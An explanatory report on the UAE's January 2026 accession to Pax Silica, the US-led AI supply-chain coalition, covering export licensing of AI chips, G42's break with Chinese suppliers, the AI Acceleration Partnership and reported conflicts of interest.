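# The UAE joins Pax Silica, the US-led coalition on AI supply chains (January 2026)

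## What Pax Silica is and how it began in December 2025

The US State Department began Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind artificial intelligence among governments it calls trusted partners. The United Arab Emirates became the ninth signatory on January 14, 2026. Saeed Al Hajeri, an Emirati minister of state, signed the Pax Silica Declaration in Abu Dhabi alongside Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, according to The National's *UAE joins US-led Pax Silica to boost AI goals* (2026).

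The name combines "pax", the Latin word for peace, with silica, the compound that manufacturers refine into silicon for computer chips. The Declaration is short, and the Singaporean government called it non-binding in *MDDI Statement on Singapore's Participation at the Pax Silica Summit* (2025). Because the text does not oblige anyone to supply chips, it matters more which parts of the supply chain each government holds and what the United States lets its partners buy.

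### The AI supply chain

The chain begins with minerals. Chipmakers need extremely pure silicon, and they and their suppliers also need critical minerals such as gallium and the rare earths, which are essential to industry and whose supply a single dispute can interrupt. Many countries mine ore, but fewer refine it into material pure enough to use, and China dominates the refining of rare earths. Helberg has said that American companies began to study their supply chains only after China restricted exports. Many had no idea where their minerals came from, he explained in the Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026), the transcript of a talk at that Washington think tank on January 29. A chip company sends its designs to a manufacturer and gets chips back, without seeing the supply chain further upstream.

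Refined silicon becomes wafers, the thin discs on which chips are made. Two Japanese firms, Shin-Etsu Chemical and SUMCO, make about half of the world's wafers for advanced electronics, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Dissecting the “Pax” in Pax Silica and Manila’s Opportunity*. Lithography machines then project circuit patterns onto the wafers with light. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes machines that use it. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates 90 percent of the world's advanced chips, according to the same analysis. American firms such as Nvidia design the processors that AI runs on, but they own no factories and depend on TSMC to manufacture their chips.

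Finished chips go into data centers, where thousands of processors run together to supply compute, the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Engineers measure these sites in megawatts or gigawatts because electricity usually limits how many chips a site can run long before floor space does. Energy is therefore a separate layer of the supply chain. Fiber-optic cables and mobile networks carry the results to users, and Helberg wants American technology to compete there too, since most people reach AI through a phone. AI models are the top layer.

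Nobody controls these upper layers as tightly as ASML controls lithography, but the United States has the customers. In Helberg's example, ore from Africa may be refined in Korea, but the final buyer is Nvidia or Apple.

### Export licenses, and what the UAE has to offer

The part of the AI supply chain that the US government controls most tightly is advanced AI chips, the processors powerful enough to fall under American export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces those controls. If an export requires a license, the company must get one from BIS before shipping. Its application names the chips, the quantity, the foreign buyer and the intended use. BIS consults the State, Defense and Energy departments, then approves the sale, refuses it, or approves it with conditions, which can cover how the buyer secures the site and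 who may use the machines.

The officials worry mainly about diversion, which means controlled goods, or access to them, passing to someone the US government did not approve. This can happen without a chip moving, because a customer on another continent can rent its compute over the internet. A buyer cannot avoid the rules by going directly to a factory in Taiwan, because they also cover chips that foreign plants make with American technology.

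A developer planning a large AI data center abroad can have the land, money and power but, without a US export license, may still lack the chips to run it. Because each license covers a stated buyer and quantity, US officials influence both whether a foreign site opens and how fast it grows. Pax Silica did not replace this procedure. The State Department runs the initiative and the Commerce Department issues the licenses, so a government can be a "trusted partner" in Pax Silica while its companies still wait for licenses. The US and the UAE had already dealt with chip exports in a separate framework, the AI Acceleration Partnership of May 2025.

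Three Abu Dhabi organizations matter most on the Emirati side. G42 is the AI group at the center of the country's AI program. Its subsidiary Core42 is a cloud and computing company. MGX is a state-backed fund that invests in AI and chips.

The UAE brings capital, cheap energy and land to the AI supply chain. The largest example is the planned UAE–US AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which is to draw five gigawatts, about the output of five large nuclear reactors. The first 500 megawatts were due in 2026, according to the UAE Embassy's *Pax Silica and UAE-US Partnerships*. To make its case for the partnership, the embassy also cites Emirati investments in the United States: stakes in the AI companies Anthropic and xAI, a tripling of Core42's data-center capacity there, and the backing that Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state investor, gives the chipmaker GlobalFoundries. The embassy has reason to pick flattering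 examples, but they give a fair idea of where the UAE fits. It is strong at the data-center end of the chain and can pay for work on the rest, but it depends on others for the chips.

### The Washington summit

The State Department launched Pax Silica at a one-day summit in Washington on December 12, 2025, chaired by Helberg. Japan, Australia, Israel, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States signed the Declaration at the start of the summit, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs in *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the “Pax Silica Summit”* (2025). Several governments sent senior officials rather than cabinet ministers. Japan sent a senior deputy minister, Singapore the permanent secretary of its digital ministry, and South Korea a second vice foreign minister.

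Taiwan, the European Union, Canada and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development took part as guests. The State Department left Taiwan off the list of participants it published the day before the summit, then named it on the initiative's website as having made "guest contributions", the Taipei Times (2025) reported. Helberg denied that Taiwan had been sidelined and said it had joined the sessions on manufacturing and semiconductors. Still, it was odd for a coalition about chips to begin with Taiwan, the home of TSMC, as a guest and without the signature of the Netherlands, the home of ASML.

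The UAE and the Netherlands attended the December meeting but did not sign the declaration. A report by the news agency IANS, carried in Lokmat Times' *‘Pax Silica' declaration aims to counter China’s growing AI ambitions* (2025), made this clear within a day, yet some accounts still count the UAE among the founders. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*, for example, says nine countries formed the alliance, including the UAE and the Netherlands, and dates the signing to December 11. Those nine are the host and the eight governments that The National lists as present in December, so the mistake probably comes from reading an attendance list as a list of signatories.

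It is unclear why the UAE waited 33 days to sign. The National reported that the UAE attended in December and signed in January but didn't explain the gap, and the business newsletter EnterpriseAM noted only that people had expected the UAE to join after the summit. The UAE may simply have waited for Helberg's tour of the region in mid-January because a ceremony in Abu Dhabi suited both sides, though this is a guess. Qatar signed during the same period, two days before the UAE. The Dutch also attended first and signed later, after six months.

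Pax Silica did not yet have much of a program in December. When reporters pressed Helberg that month on what signatories would have to do, he mentioned information sharing and said his team was still mapping out its "lines of efforts", according to Science|Business' *Pax Silica is an attempt to circumvent China*. Julia Hess, who studies the chip industry at the Berlin think tank Interface, told the publication that the documents looked to her like "a largely symbolic gesture". She thought investments would take five years, or more realistically ten, to pay off, even if governments took the initiative seriously.

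Helberg had a fuller answer by the end of January. At Hudson he divided the work into three tracks:

- **Membership.** The State Department would keep recruiting governments with something particular to contribute, then set up working groups around each one's expertise. Singapore was his example, for its ports as much as for its chips.
- **Policy.** Members would agree on what counts as a sensitive technology and as critical infrastructure, and on how to answer dumping, the practice of flooding a market with cheap goods until rivals close. They would also promote light regulation of AI.
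- **Projects.** Two or more members would try out ventures in industrial capacity (factories, refineries, chip plants) and in logistics, and the group would scale up whatever worked. Private companies would run them.

The policy track is the most demanding for a country like the UAE. Helberg gave the example of a partner whose biggest port turns out to belong to a foreign military. He argued that the United States needs to know this will not happen in a country it builds its supply chains through. A shared definition of critical infrastructure therefore soon leads to positions on who may own a partner's ports and networks. The projects track is less demanding because no member has to join any given venture.

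### Who has signed

Helberg said at Hudson that he thought the members together held 76 percent of the world's chipmaking capacity. He gave no breakdown, so it is unclear whether he counted Taiwan. The coalition has grown a good deal since then.

| Date of signature | Signatories |
|---|---|
| December 12, 2025 | Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, United Kingdom, United States |
| January 12, 2026 | Qatar |
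| January 14 | United Arab Emirates |
| February 20 | India |
| March 17 | Sweden |
| April 16–17 | Finland, Philippines |
| May 6 | Norway |
| June 23–26 | European Union, Germany, Greece, Netherlands; most lists add Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Panama, Paraguay and Portugal |
| July 31 | Italy |
| Taking part without signing | Canada, Taiwan, Estonia (observer) |

Qatar signed on January 12, according to The National and the trade publication MeriTalk, though the date often appears as January 13. India signed at its own AI summit in New Delhi, according to Chronicle India's *India, US Sign Pax Silica Declaration at AI Impact Summit* (2026). Sweden's foreign minister signed on a visit to Houston, according to GovCon Exec's *Sweden Joins US-Led Pax Silica Initiative to Strengthen Technology Cooperation*. Italy signed in Brindisi, according to the Italian Ministry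 of Foreign Affairs' *Italy joins the Pax Silica* (2026), and no later signature was known by late November.

Some reports said the Netherlands joined in December 2025, but it was only a participant then. Its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, signed in Washington on June 24, 2026, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands joins Pax Silica alliance and boosts cooperation on AI* (2026). (One line of that announcement has "23 July", evidently a mistake for June.) Taiwan has still not signed. Focus Taiwan (2026) described it in June as a "non-signatory participant", represented at that month's summit by a deputy minister of digital affairs.

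The EU's signature was the bigger surprise, because in January Helberg had told the Hudson audience that the EU was in "incredibly ill health" and regulated its AI industry out of existence, though he saw common ground on economic security. Five months later a senior Commission official flew to the United States to sign, a spokesperson confirmed in Adnkronos' *EU, ‘Pax Silica signed, senior official at summit today’* (2026). The European Commission's notice, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), presents signing as compatible with the EU's push for technological sovereignty.

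The total number of signatories is uncertain. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, counts 25 by August 2026 in *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution*, while the table gives as many as 27. The discrepancy is in the June row. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) reports that the State Department announced nine new parties on the first day of that month's summit, but the longer lists have twelve. Signatures on the second day may account for some of the difference.

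Confusion with another document may account for the rest. Thirty-five governments signed a separate statement on AI opportunity at the same summit, according to *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second “Pax Silica Summit”* (2026), from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Middle East AI News, in *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026), took this to mean that Pax Silica had 35 members, but also noted that Bahrain had signed the statement without joining the coalition. Similarly, Estonia became an observer on June 25 and signed a text on AI the same day, according to the Estonian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Minister Tsahkna* (2026).

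ORF America's *Pax Silica Will Under-Deliver without Further Steps* called the first set of partners "a bit haphazard" and raised concerns about the absence of Canada, Taiwan, the EU and India. Two of those four have since signed. But the group has grown from nine members, most with an obvious role in the chip industry or in paying for chips, to about 25 with much less in common, so membership distinguishes the UAE less than it did in January.

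### Is it aimed at China?

Helberg said at Hudson that when people discuss supply chains, they jump to the conclusion that "this is a China strategy", but that "it's an America strategy". He said the aim is for American companies to have mines, factories and shipping they can rely on at a competitive price. The Declaration does not name China.

Few outsiders fully accept the denial. The IANS report presented the Declaration as part of an American effort to counter China's strength in AI and minerals, and Science|Business interpreted it as an attempt to keep Beijing from controlling the supply chain's bottlenecks. The Australian Institute's analysis argues that uniting the countries that make chips and chipmaking machines also gives the United States influence over what Chinese industry can obtain. The Declaration's wording is general enough to cover two different aims, protecting one's own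 supply and restricting a rival's.

Much of the evidence against Helberg comes from his own statements. In the same talk, he described an unnamed country that habitually drives down commodity prices whenever a competitor appears. When a reporter suggested that he was avoiding the subject of China, he replied that at least half the conversation had been about it. Science|Business reported that he has also said members must be "fundamentally aligned with the United States on broader geopolitical issues", which would be a strange requirement if the plan were about cheaper shipping.

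In the week of the summit, however, the administration announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, an advanced AI chip, to China. ORF America rightly thought this was hard to square with the stakes described at the summit. The decision also makes it hard to see Pax Silica as part of a blockade. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) offers an interpretation that fits both facts better, which is that the initiative is the first stage of an effort to promote the American technology stack, meaning American chips, cloud services and models together. Among its evidence is that "artificial intelligence" appears seven times in the Declaration and "semiconductors" once. Helberg said much the same at Hudson: "We want everyone on the American stack."

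On that reading, the dispute over labels matters less than it seems, because a country that puts its data centers, networks and models on American technology has mostly stopped buying the Chinese alternative. The denial is true in a narrow sense, since a non-binding text obliges no signatory to give up trade with China. When an Australian journalist asked Helberg in December whether members would have to curb their exports to China, he gave no direct answer. The denial is not convincing as an account of the initiative's purpose.

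It may still have been useful to governments that did not want to choose sides publicly. In an interview at Hudson, Joel Scanlon asked Helberg whether he worried about partners that had been happy to take both American and Chinese business. Helberg replied that a purity test would soon leave the United States without friends, because many countries had dealt with China when doing so was politically acceptable. He said the policy was "trust but verify", and that partners would have to adopt strict standards and specific safeguards before the United States took them at their word.

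## The UAE, Chinese technology and American chips before Pax Silica, 2019–2025

Few partners fitted Scanlon's description better than the UAE, which for years bought both American weapons and Chinese communications equipment. In 2019 Etisalat, its largest telecoms operator, chose the Chinese company Huawei to help build its 5G network. The first Trump administration was then urging allies to keep Huawei out of their networks, arguing that the Chinese government could use the equipment to spy and that allies who bought it would put intelligence sharing with the United States at risk.

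### Huawei and the F-35 sale

In 2021 the disagreement spread to arms sales. On January 19, the last full day of Trump's first term, the UAE finalized contracts for about $23 billion of American arms. The contracts covered up to 50 F-35A stealth fighters at $10.4 billion, 18 drones at just under $3 billion and $10 billion in munitions, according to the UAE Embassy's *United Arab Emirates Embassy in Washington, DC Statement on Letters of Agreement* (2021). C4ISRNET's *F-35 fighters, 5G networks, and how the UAE is trying to balance* reported that the Biden administration then tried to attach security requirements to protect the jets from Chinese espionage, while the UAE kept working with Huawei.

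On December 14, 2021, the UAE suspended the talks. An Emirati official cited "technical requirements, sovereign operational restrictions, and cost/benefit analysis", according to Salem, Hansler and Alkhaldi in *UAE suspends multi-billion dollar weapons deal in sign of growing frustration*. The statement did not mention China, though "sovereign operational restrictions" presumably meant American limits on how the UAE could use the aircraft. The Soufan Center, a security research group, reported in *UAE Balks at F-35 Purchase as Chinese Influence in Gulf Looms Large* (2021) that Emirati officials objected to a sale that depended on limiting their relations with China. It interpreted the UAE's purchase of French Rafale fighters as an attempt to get the Americans to drop their remaining conditions.

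So the UAE gave up the F-35 and kept Huawei, which it could do because France was willing to sell it a capable fighter. Two years later, US officials made a similar demand over AI chips, but France had no alternative to offer.

### G42 breaks with its Chinese suppliers

Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president, controls G42. A September 2025 New York Times investigation, republished by the Pulitzer board in *Staff of The New York Times*, reported that he wanted American chips for the company and met Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, on his yacht to pursue them. Biden's national security staff had serious doubts because the UAE had held joint exercises with the Chinese military and G42 had partnerships with a range of Chinese technology companies. They feared that China would gain access to Emirati data centers and use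 them to develop weapons.

Huawei helped build G42's own infrastructure, according to Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale*, a partisan report that draws mostly on press investigations. The report also lists the Beijing Genomics Institute, a genetics group, among G42's close partners. The US government had blacklisted both Huawei and the institute.

In 2023 the Biden administration extended its chip controls from China to several other countries, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia. Companies then needed an export license to ship advanced chips to the UAE. *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (Winter-Levy, 2025) attributes the extension to officials' suspicion that Chinese institutions were renting such chips through foreign cloud services, or building data centers under shell companies in countries that could still import the chips.

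The 2023 controls also require sellers to get a license before supplying advanced AI chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the chips are delivered to the UAE, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq (2026).

Alan Estevez, the Commerce Department under secretary responsible for export controls, later said he had warned the sheikh that sharing technology with Washington ruled out sharing it with Beijing: "You're going to have to make a choice." After months of negotiation, G42 sold its holdings in Chinese companies, removed its Huawei technology and took on Microsoft as a partner. Winter-Levy recounts that the US government granted some of the licenses in return.

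G42's break with China may not have been clean. The Senate report cites a July 2024 Bloomberg story that Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment firm, took over G42's China fund. If so, G42 kept its promise, but Emirati money stayed invested in China. Removing Huawei equipment was probably the more useful concession, because suspect hardware inside a data center can expose the machines around it, while shares in a Chinese company mostly give the owner a reason to stay on good terms with China. However, this concession covered G42's systems but not the country's phone networks.

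Microsoft announced its investment in April 2024. It put $1.5 billion into G42, and its president, Brad Smith, joined the board. With the money came an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which despite its name is a binding contract between two companies. By Microsoft's account, they drafted it in close consultation with both governments and took suggestions from members of Congress. It commits them to meet or exceed US standards on:

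- cybersecurity and the physical security of sites
- export controls and technology transfer
- data protection and responsible use of AI
- "know your customer" checks, which establish who is really renting the machines

The arrangement placed an American company, Microsoft, between G42 and the chips. Microsoft held the licenses, which under Biden allowed it to build up the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s, an older chip, in the UAE. The actual number of chips was lower because they included the newer, more powerful H100 and H200. G42 itself got access to only a small number of powerful chips, with rules on how it could use them, according to the Times investigation. Microsoft's role was awkward in one respect, because it now partly owned the company it was vouching for.

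### What the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed

Negotiating like this with each country was slow, and the Biden administration wanted a standard procedure. On January 13, 2025, a week before it left office, it published the AI Diffusion Rule. Eighteen allies would keep essentially unrestricted access to American chips, and countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, would get practically none. Most of the world fell in between and would face limits. In *Trump’s Reversal on AI Diffusion Controls Raises New Questions*, Bean lists the UAE in this middle tier, with Israel, Singapore and India.

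Chips could still have reached the UAE in quantity by three routes:

- The country as a whole could import the equivalent of 50,000 Nvidia H100s until 2027, and double that if it reached an agreement with the US government, according to Steptoe's *The Diffusion Rule Is Retired but AI Remains in Geopolitical Crosshairs*. Officials would presume approval up to the limit and refuse applications beyond it, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) set out.
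- G42 could apply to become an approved data-center operator. Its chips would then not count toward the national limit. It would have to make security commitments that the Americans could verify, and give assurances that it would not use the chips for purposes such as mass surveillance.
- Microsoft and other American cloud companies could get blanket permission to build abroad, provided that each kept at least half of its controlled chips in the United States and no more than 7 percent in any one middle-tier country.

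Under the 7 percent limit, an American company that wanted to install one gigawatt of such chips in the UAE would have needed more than 14 gigawatts of them worldwide (1 ÷ 0.07 ≈ 14.3). The rule would have allowed a sizable Emirati AI industry, but it would have made a five-gigawatt campus very hard to fill.

Nvidia and Oracle lobbied intensely against the rule, which Oracle called "by far history's worst government technology idea". They argued that countries facing American limits would buy from China instead. Winter-Levy replied that there was no evidence China could export advanced AI chips in large numbers, since it was still smuggling and stockpiling Western ones for its own use. In April 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommended that any revised rule keep something like a cap for countries able to overtake the US in AI, and named two, the UAE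 and Saudi Arabia (CNAS 2025).

The Trump administration dropped the Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule on May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the rule would have stifled innovation and harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status".

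Despite the term "rescission", BIS stopped enforcing the new requirements without formally repealing them, and the older controls remained in force, as Mondaq points out. The UAE therefore no longer faced the cap but was still subject to the 2023 license requirement.

### The AI Acceleration Partnership

The two governments announced the AI Acceleration Partnership on May 15, during Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi. The US Department of Commerce's short *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* commits the United States to facilitating technology cooperation, including the launch of a one-gigawatt data center as part of the planned five-gigawatt site. The project must meet "robust US security standards". The UAE has a program of investment in American digital infrastructure, and the two governments agree to make it easier for Emirati funds to invest in the United States. They gave themselves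 30 days to set up a working group to monitor progress.

The Treasury had started on the investment promise a week earlier, with a fast-track pilot program for foreign investors. The UAE had reportedly long lobbied for such a program, according to the Senate report.

People often describe the Emirati investment as matching, with a dollar going to American data centers for each dollar spent at home. Brett McGurk, a former White House coordinator for the Middle East who now advises the technology company Cisco, said the Gulf states were prepared to reinvest "dollar for dollar" in the American build-out. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* quotes him approvingly. At the time, the ambassador spoke more carefully of "dual investments", one in Abu Dhabi and one in the United States, without giving a ratio (Al Otaiba, 2025, *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the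 U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*). The governments may have agreed on a ratio, but their published text does not include one.

The campus will cover 10 square miles and run on nuclear, solar and gas power, according to the US Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). G42 builds it and operates it in partnership with American companies. Almost half of the world's population lives within 3,200 kilometers of the UAE, close enough for cloud services to respond quickly. The compute is for American hyperscalers (the handful of companies that run the largest cloud services) and other approved cloud providers. The two governments also promised to tighten checks on customers.

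Al Otaiba named G42, OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank as partners in the project. They are building the part called Stargate UAE first. He expected 200 megawatts in 2026, and the embassy has since raised that figure to 500. He also described a "Regulated Technology Environment", in which Emirati organizations that acquire controlled American technology accept regular audits, third-party validation and oversight by both governments.

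Neither government put chip numbers in these documents, so the available figures come from leaks. The Times investigation reported that US negotiators received a proposal in early May 2025 to raise the UAE's supply from about 100,000 advanced chips a year to 500,000, with a fifth of them for G42. The higher figure is believable because it fits the size of the site. Lennart Heim, then at the research organization RAND, wrote that five gigawatts would support up to 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips, according to The National (2025). That many chips would take five years to deliver at the reported rate and is 50 times the basic national limit in the AI Diffusion Rule, before allowing for the B200's greater speed.

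Some Trump administration officials thought the United States was asking for too little and wanted the UAE to guarantee in advance that it would cancel military exercises with China or stop sharing technology with Chinese companies. David Feith, the senior director for technology at the National Security Council, had pushed to restrict foreign access to the best chips for at least a year, but Trump fired him in early April. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, then became a leading figure in the talks. He argued that further demands could wreck the deal and that negotiators could settle the security guarantees later.

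The UAE had also wanted TSMC to build a chip factory in the country, but the final deal did not include American approval for one.

### The first approvals, September and November 2025

The chips took much longer than the announcement suggested. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) attributes the delay to resistance in several parts of the government. The State Department hinted at continuing worries about transferring sensitive technology, and members of Congress repeated intelligence warnings about the UAE's relationship with China. The Commerce Department reportedly withheld approvals until it had pressed the UAE to keep its investment promises. In practice, then, the UAE had to invest in the United States to get the chips, although the text did not include that condition.

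Microsoft came first, with a Commerce Department license in September 2025 to ship the equivalent of 60,400 more A100s, this time as GB300s from Nvidia's far more powerful Blackwell generation. Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access* described this as nearly tripling the company's compute in the country. Microsoft's own figures imply an almost fourfold increase, from the equivalent of 21,500 A100s to 81,900.

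In early November Smith said he thought direct access to the most advanced chips would be "part of G42's future", according to ARY News' *Microsoft to invest over $15 billion in UAE*. On November 19 the US Department of Commerce approved G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, on condition that it met "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to the department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. The department did not publish those requirements, and BIS was still discussing them with G42. Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, received approval for the same quantity on the same day.

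| Date | Buyer | Quantity | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden administration | Microsoft | Equivalent of 21,500 A100s | Licensed and in the UAE |
| May 2025 | UAE as a whole | 500,000 advanced chips a year, a fifth for G42 | Reported, not in the official text |
| September 2025 | Microsoft | Equivalent of 60,400 more A100s, as GB300s | Licensed |
| November 19, 2025 | G42 | Equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s | Approved with conditions |

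The rows do not add up to a total, because an A100 and a GB300 are very different machines. Electricity gives a better idea of scale. Heim's estimate for the campus also yields a rough figure for the power that each chip needs, including its share of the cooling and other equipment:

- 5,000,000 kilowatts ÷ 2,500,000 chips = 2 kilowatts per chip
- 35,000 chips × 2 kilowatts = 70,000 kilowatts, or 70 megawatts
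- 70 megawatts ÷ 5,000 megawatts = 1.4 percent of the campus

Heim was writing about the B200, and the GB300 uses more power. Just Security estimates that 35,000 of the newer chips would fill a 100-megawatt data center, or about 2.9 kilowatts per chip and 2 percent of the campus. The chips approved for G42 would therefore need between 70 and 100 megawatts. That is a large data center by ordinary standards and up to half of the 200 megawatts first planned for 2026, but the number of chips is only about a third of the 100,000 a year that G42 had reportedly hoped for.

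Al Otaiba welcomed the decision as "another milestone in the trusted and enduring partnership", according to The National's *US approves export of Nvidia AI chips to UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2025). He did not confirm the arrival of a first batch of Nvidia chips until May 2026, and he did not say how many it contained. When the UAE signed the Pax Silica Declaration in January 2026, it had permission for a small part of what it wanted and still needed a license for the rest. The Commerce Department lifted that requirement in July 2026.

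### Could the chips still help China?

Critics of the deal worry most that technology will be diverted to China. The most serious allegation is that G42 supplied technology that China used to improve its missiles. The Senate report bases this allegation on an October 2025 Financial Times article about Biden-era intelligence, so the public evidence for it is indirect. If the allegation is true, the danger existed before any large chip sale.

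G42 had told the Times the previous month that it was committed to safeguards, auditing and coordination with the Americans to keep US technology out of the wrong hands. Al Otaiba points to the UAE's record of operating some of the most sophisticated American weapons and running a civilian nuclear program under strict safeguards with American cooperation. The embassy adds that G42 is piloting a system to let US partners see in real time who is using the chips.

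These replies are fairly convincing about the theft of hardware, because racks of chips are hard to remove unnoticed from a guarded site where American companies work. Remote access is harder to police. A customer can look legitimate and still be acting for someone else, so preventing misuse depends entirely on the checks and on someone enforcing them. Audits of a data center also do nothing about Emirati exercises with the Chinese military, which the dissenting officials had wanted to stop.

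### Should so much compute be in the Gulf?

Apart from smuggling, another worry is that the United States will lose some physical control over a technology it considers strategic if cheap power and generous investors draw the largest data centers to the Gulf. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* argues that cloud companies follow economic logic, not national security priorities, and will build where electricity is cheap and obstacles are few. Heim noted in May 2025 that the Abu Dhabi campus was bigger than any other major AI infrastructure project announced by then.

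Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, replied that American companies would run the data centers and sell American-managed cloud services from them. Sacks argued on a podcast that the choice was whether "we want these countries to be the piggy bank" for American AI or for Chinese AI.

The argument that the UAE could turn to China instead was weak on chips in 2025, because China had few to sell. On the day it dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS also warned companies about the risks of using Huawei's AI chips, which made them even less attractive. The argument was stronger on capital, because Emirati funds could invest in Chinese companies as well as American ones, and their money would also help pay for data centers in the United States. But even with American operators and investment, the machines in the UAE would still be on the territory of a future government in Abu Dhabi.

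### The Trump family's crypto company

The remaining objection concerns the negotiators. On January 16, 2025, four days before Trump's inauguration, two of Sheikh Tahnoon's lieutenants, who also held top positions at G42, signed a contract to invest $500 million in the cryptocurrency company World Liberty Financial. The Trump family had founded the company with the family of Steve Witkoff, who was about to become Trump's envoy to the Middle East. A company tied to the sheikh received 49 percent of World Liberty, which confirmed the transaction to Weiss (2026), in *How a ‘spy sheikh’ bought 49% of the Trump family’s flagship crypto*. Trump family entities reportedly received at least $187 million up front and the Witkoffs at least $31 million, according to the Senate report.

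Another deal followed in May, two weeks before the chip agreement. MGX, which Sheikh Tahnoon chairs, used World Liberty's stablecoin to invest $2 billion in the crypto exchange Binance. A stablecoin is a digital token with a fixed price, in this case one dollar. The issuer receives a dollar for each token, invests it and keeps the return. At 4 percent, $2 billion would earn $80 million a year, and the Trump family would receive about $30 million of that, according to a Bloomberg estimate cited in the Senate report.

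World Liberty, MGX and the White House all deny a connection with the chips. World Liberty's spokesman called the claim "100% false" and objected to holding a private American company to a special standard when it raises capital. MGX said it had compared several stablecoins and chosen this one for its business suitability, the assets behind it and its compliance history. The White House said that Witkoff had been kept informed about the chip talks but had not taken part, and that Sacks had no financial interest in the deal. It also said that Trump has no conflict of interest because his assets are in a trust that his children manage.

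That last reply is the weakest because, as the Times investigation noted, Trump still benefits from the trust. The Times interviewed more than 75 people and found no evidence that either side had explicitly offered one deal in return for the other. The slow licensing is also some evidence against the idea that the investments simply bought access to the chips, because G42 waited ten months after the first investment for an approval that covered a small part of its plans. Sacks also had a policy argument for selling the chips, which many technology executives shared. But there was a conflict of interest even without a proven bargain, because officials decided a matter in which their families had money at stake with the other side.

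The 49 percent stake was still secret when the UAE joined Pax Silica at a ceremony in Abu Dhabi. The Wall Street Journal revealed it seventeen days later, on January 31, 2026.

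## Jacob Helberg's tour of the Gulf and Israel, January 2026

Jacob Helberg attended the ceremony in Abu Dhabi during a tour that also took him to Qatar, Saudi Arabia and Israel. The State Department announced that he would be in the region through January 18, according to JNS's *US economic envoy begins trip to Israel, Gulf states*. He was recruiting members for Pax Silica, and he claimed that the initiative could also bring Israel closer to Arab governments that do not recognize it.

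### Helberg's career and his views on China

Helberg was raised in Paris. His father's parents survived the Holocaust, and his mother's were Jews who had moved to France from Tunisia. He was on the founding team of GeoQuant, a firm that forecasts political risk. From 2016 to 2020 he led Google's internal policy work against foreign interference in its products, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Jacob Helberg*. Meridian's *The Honorable Jacob Helberg* summarizes his 2021 book, *The Wires of War*, as arguing for a "far more muscular" American strategy against China's technological ambitions.

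He later advised Alex Karp, chief executive of the data-analysis company Palantir, and founded the Hill and Valley Forum, which brings technology executives together with members of Congress. From 2022 to 2024 he sat on the US-China commission, which advises Congress, according to the Milken Institute's *Jacob Helberg*.

Helberg was a major donor to Joe Biden in 2020, then gave more than $1 million to Trump's 2024 campaign. He attributed the change partly to the Democrats' move to the left, including on Israel, according to Jewish Insider's *Jacob Helberg is betting AI will be a bridge*. The article also calls him a China hawk, which is another reason to doubt his denial that Pax Silica is aimed at China.

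The Senate confirmed Helberg in October 2025, two months before the Washington summit. His formal title is under secretary for economic growth, energy and the environment, which the State Department usually shortens to economic affairs. The job put him in charge of much of America's economic diplomacy.

He also had a financial interest in the industry. At the time of his confirmation hearing, Shaw (2025) reported in *Tech Insider Helberg Poised to Shape U.S. Foreign Policy* that Helberg and his husband, the venture capitalist Keith Rabois, planned to keep hundreds of investments, including stakes in OpenAI and SpaceX. Helberg acknowledged a heightened risk of conflicts of interest. OpenAI is a partner in Stargate UAE, so if he kept that stake, he owned part of a company that could gain from closer ties with Abu Dhabi.

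### A "coalition of capabilities"

Helberg announced the upcoming Gulf signings in a Reuters interview, which Business Recorder published on January 11 as *Qatar, UAE to join US-led effort to bolster technology supply chain* (2026). He expected Qatar to sign on January 12 and the UAE on January 15, but the UAE signed on January 14. He called Pax Silica a "coalition of capabilities", meaning that the State Department chooses members for their industries and companies rather than their existing alliances.

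The phrase explains how Israel and Qatar could both be members. Israel offers chip design and cybersecurity, Qatar offers money and energy, and neither has to approve of the other. But capabilities were not the only requirement, because Helberg had also said in December that members must be "fundamentally aligned" with the United States. "Capability" also has a broad meaning here. None of the Gulf states makes advanced chips, so for them it means capital, energy, minerals or a useful location.

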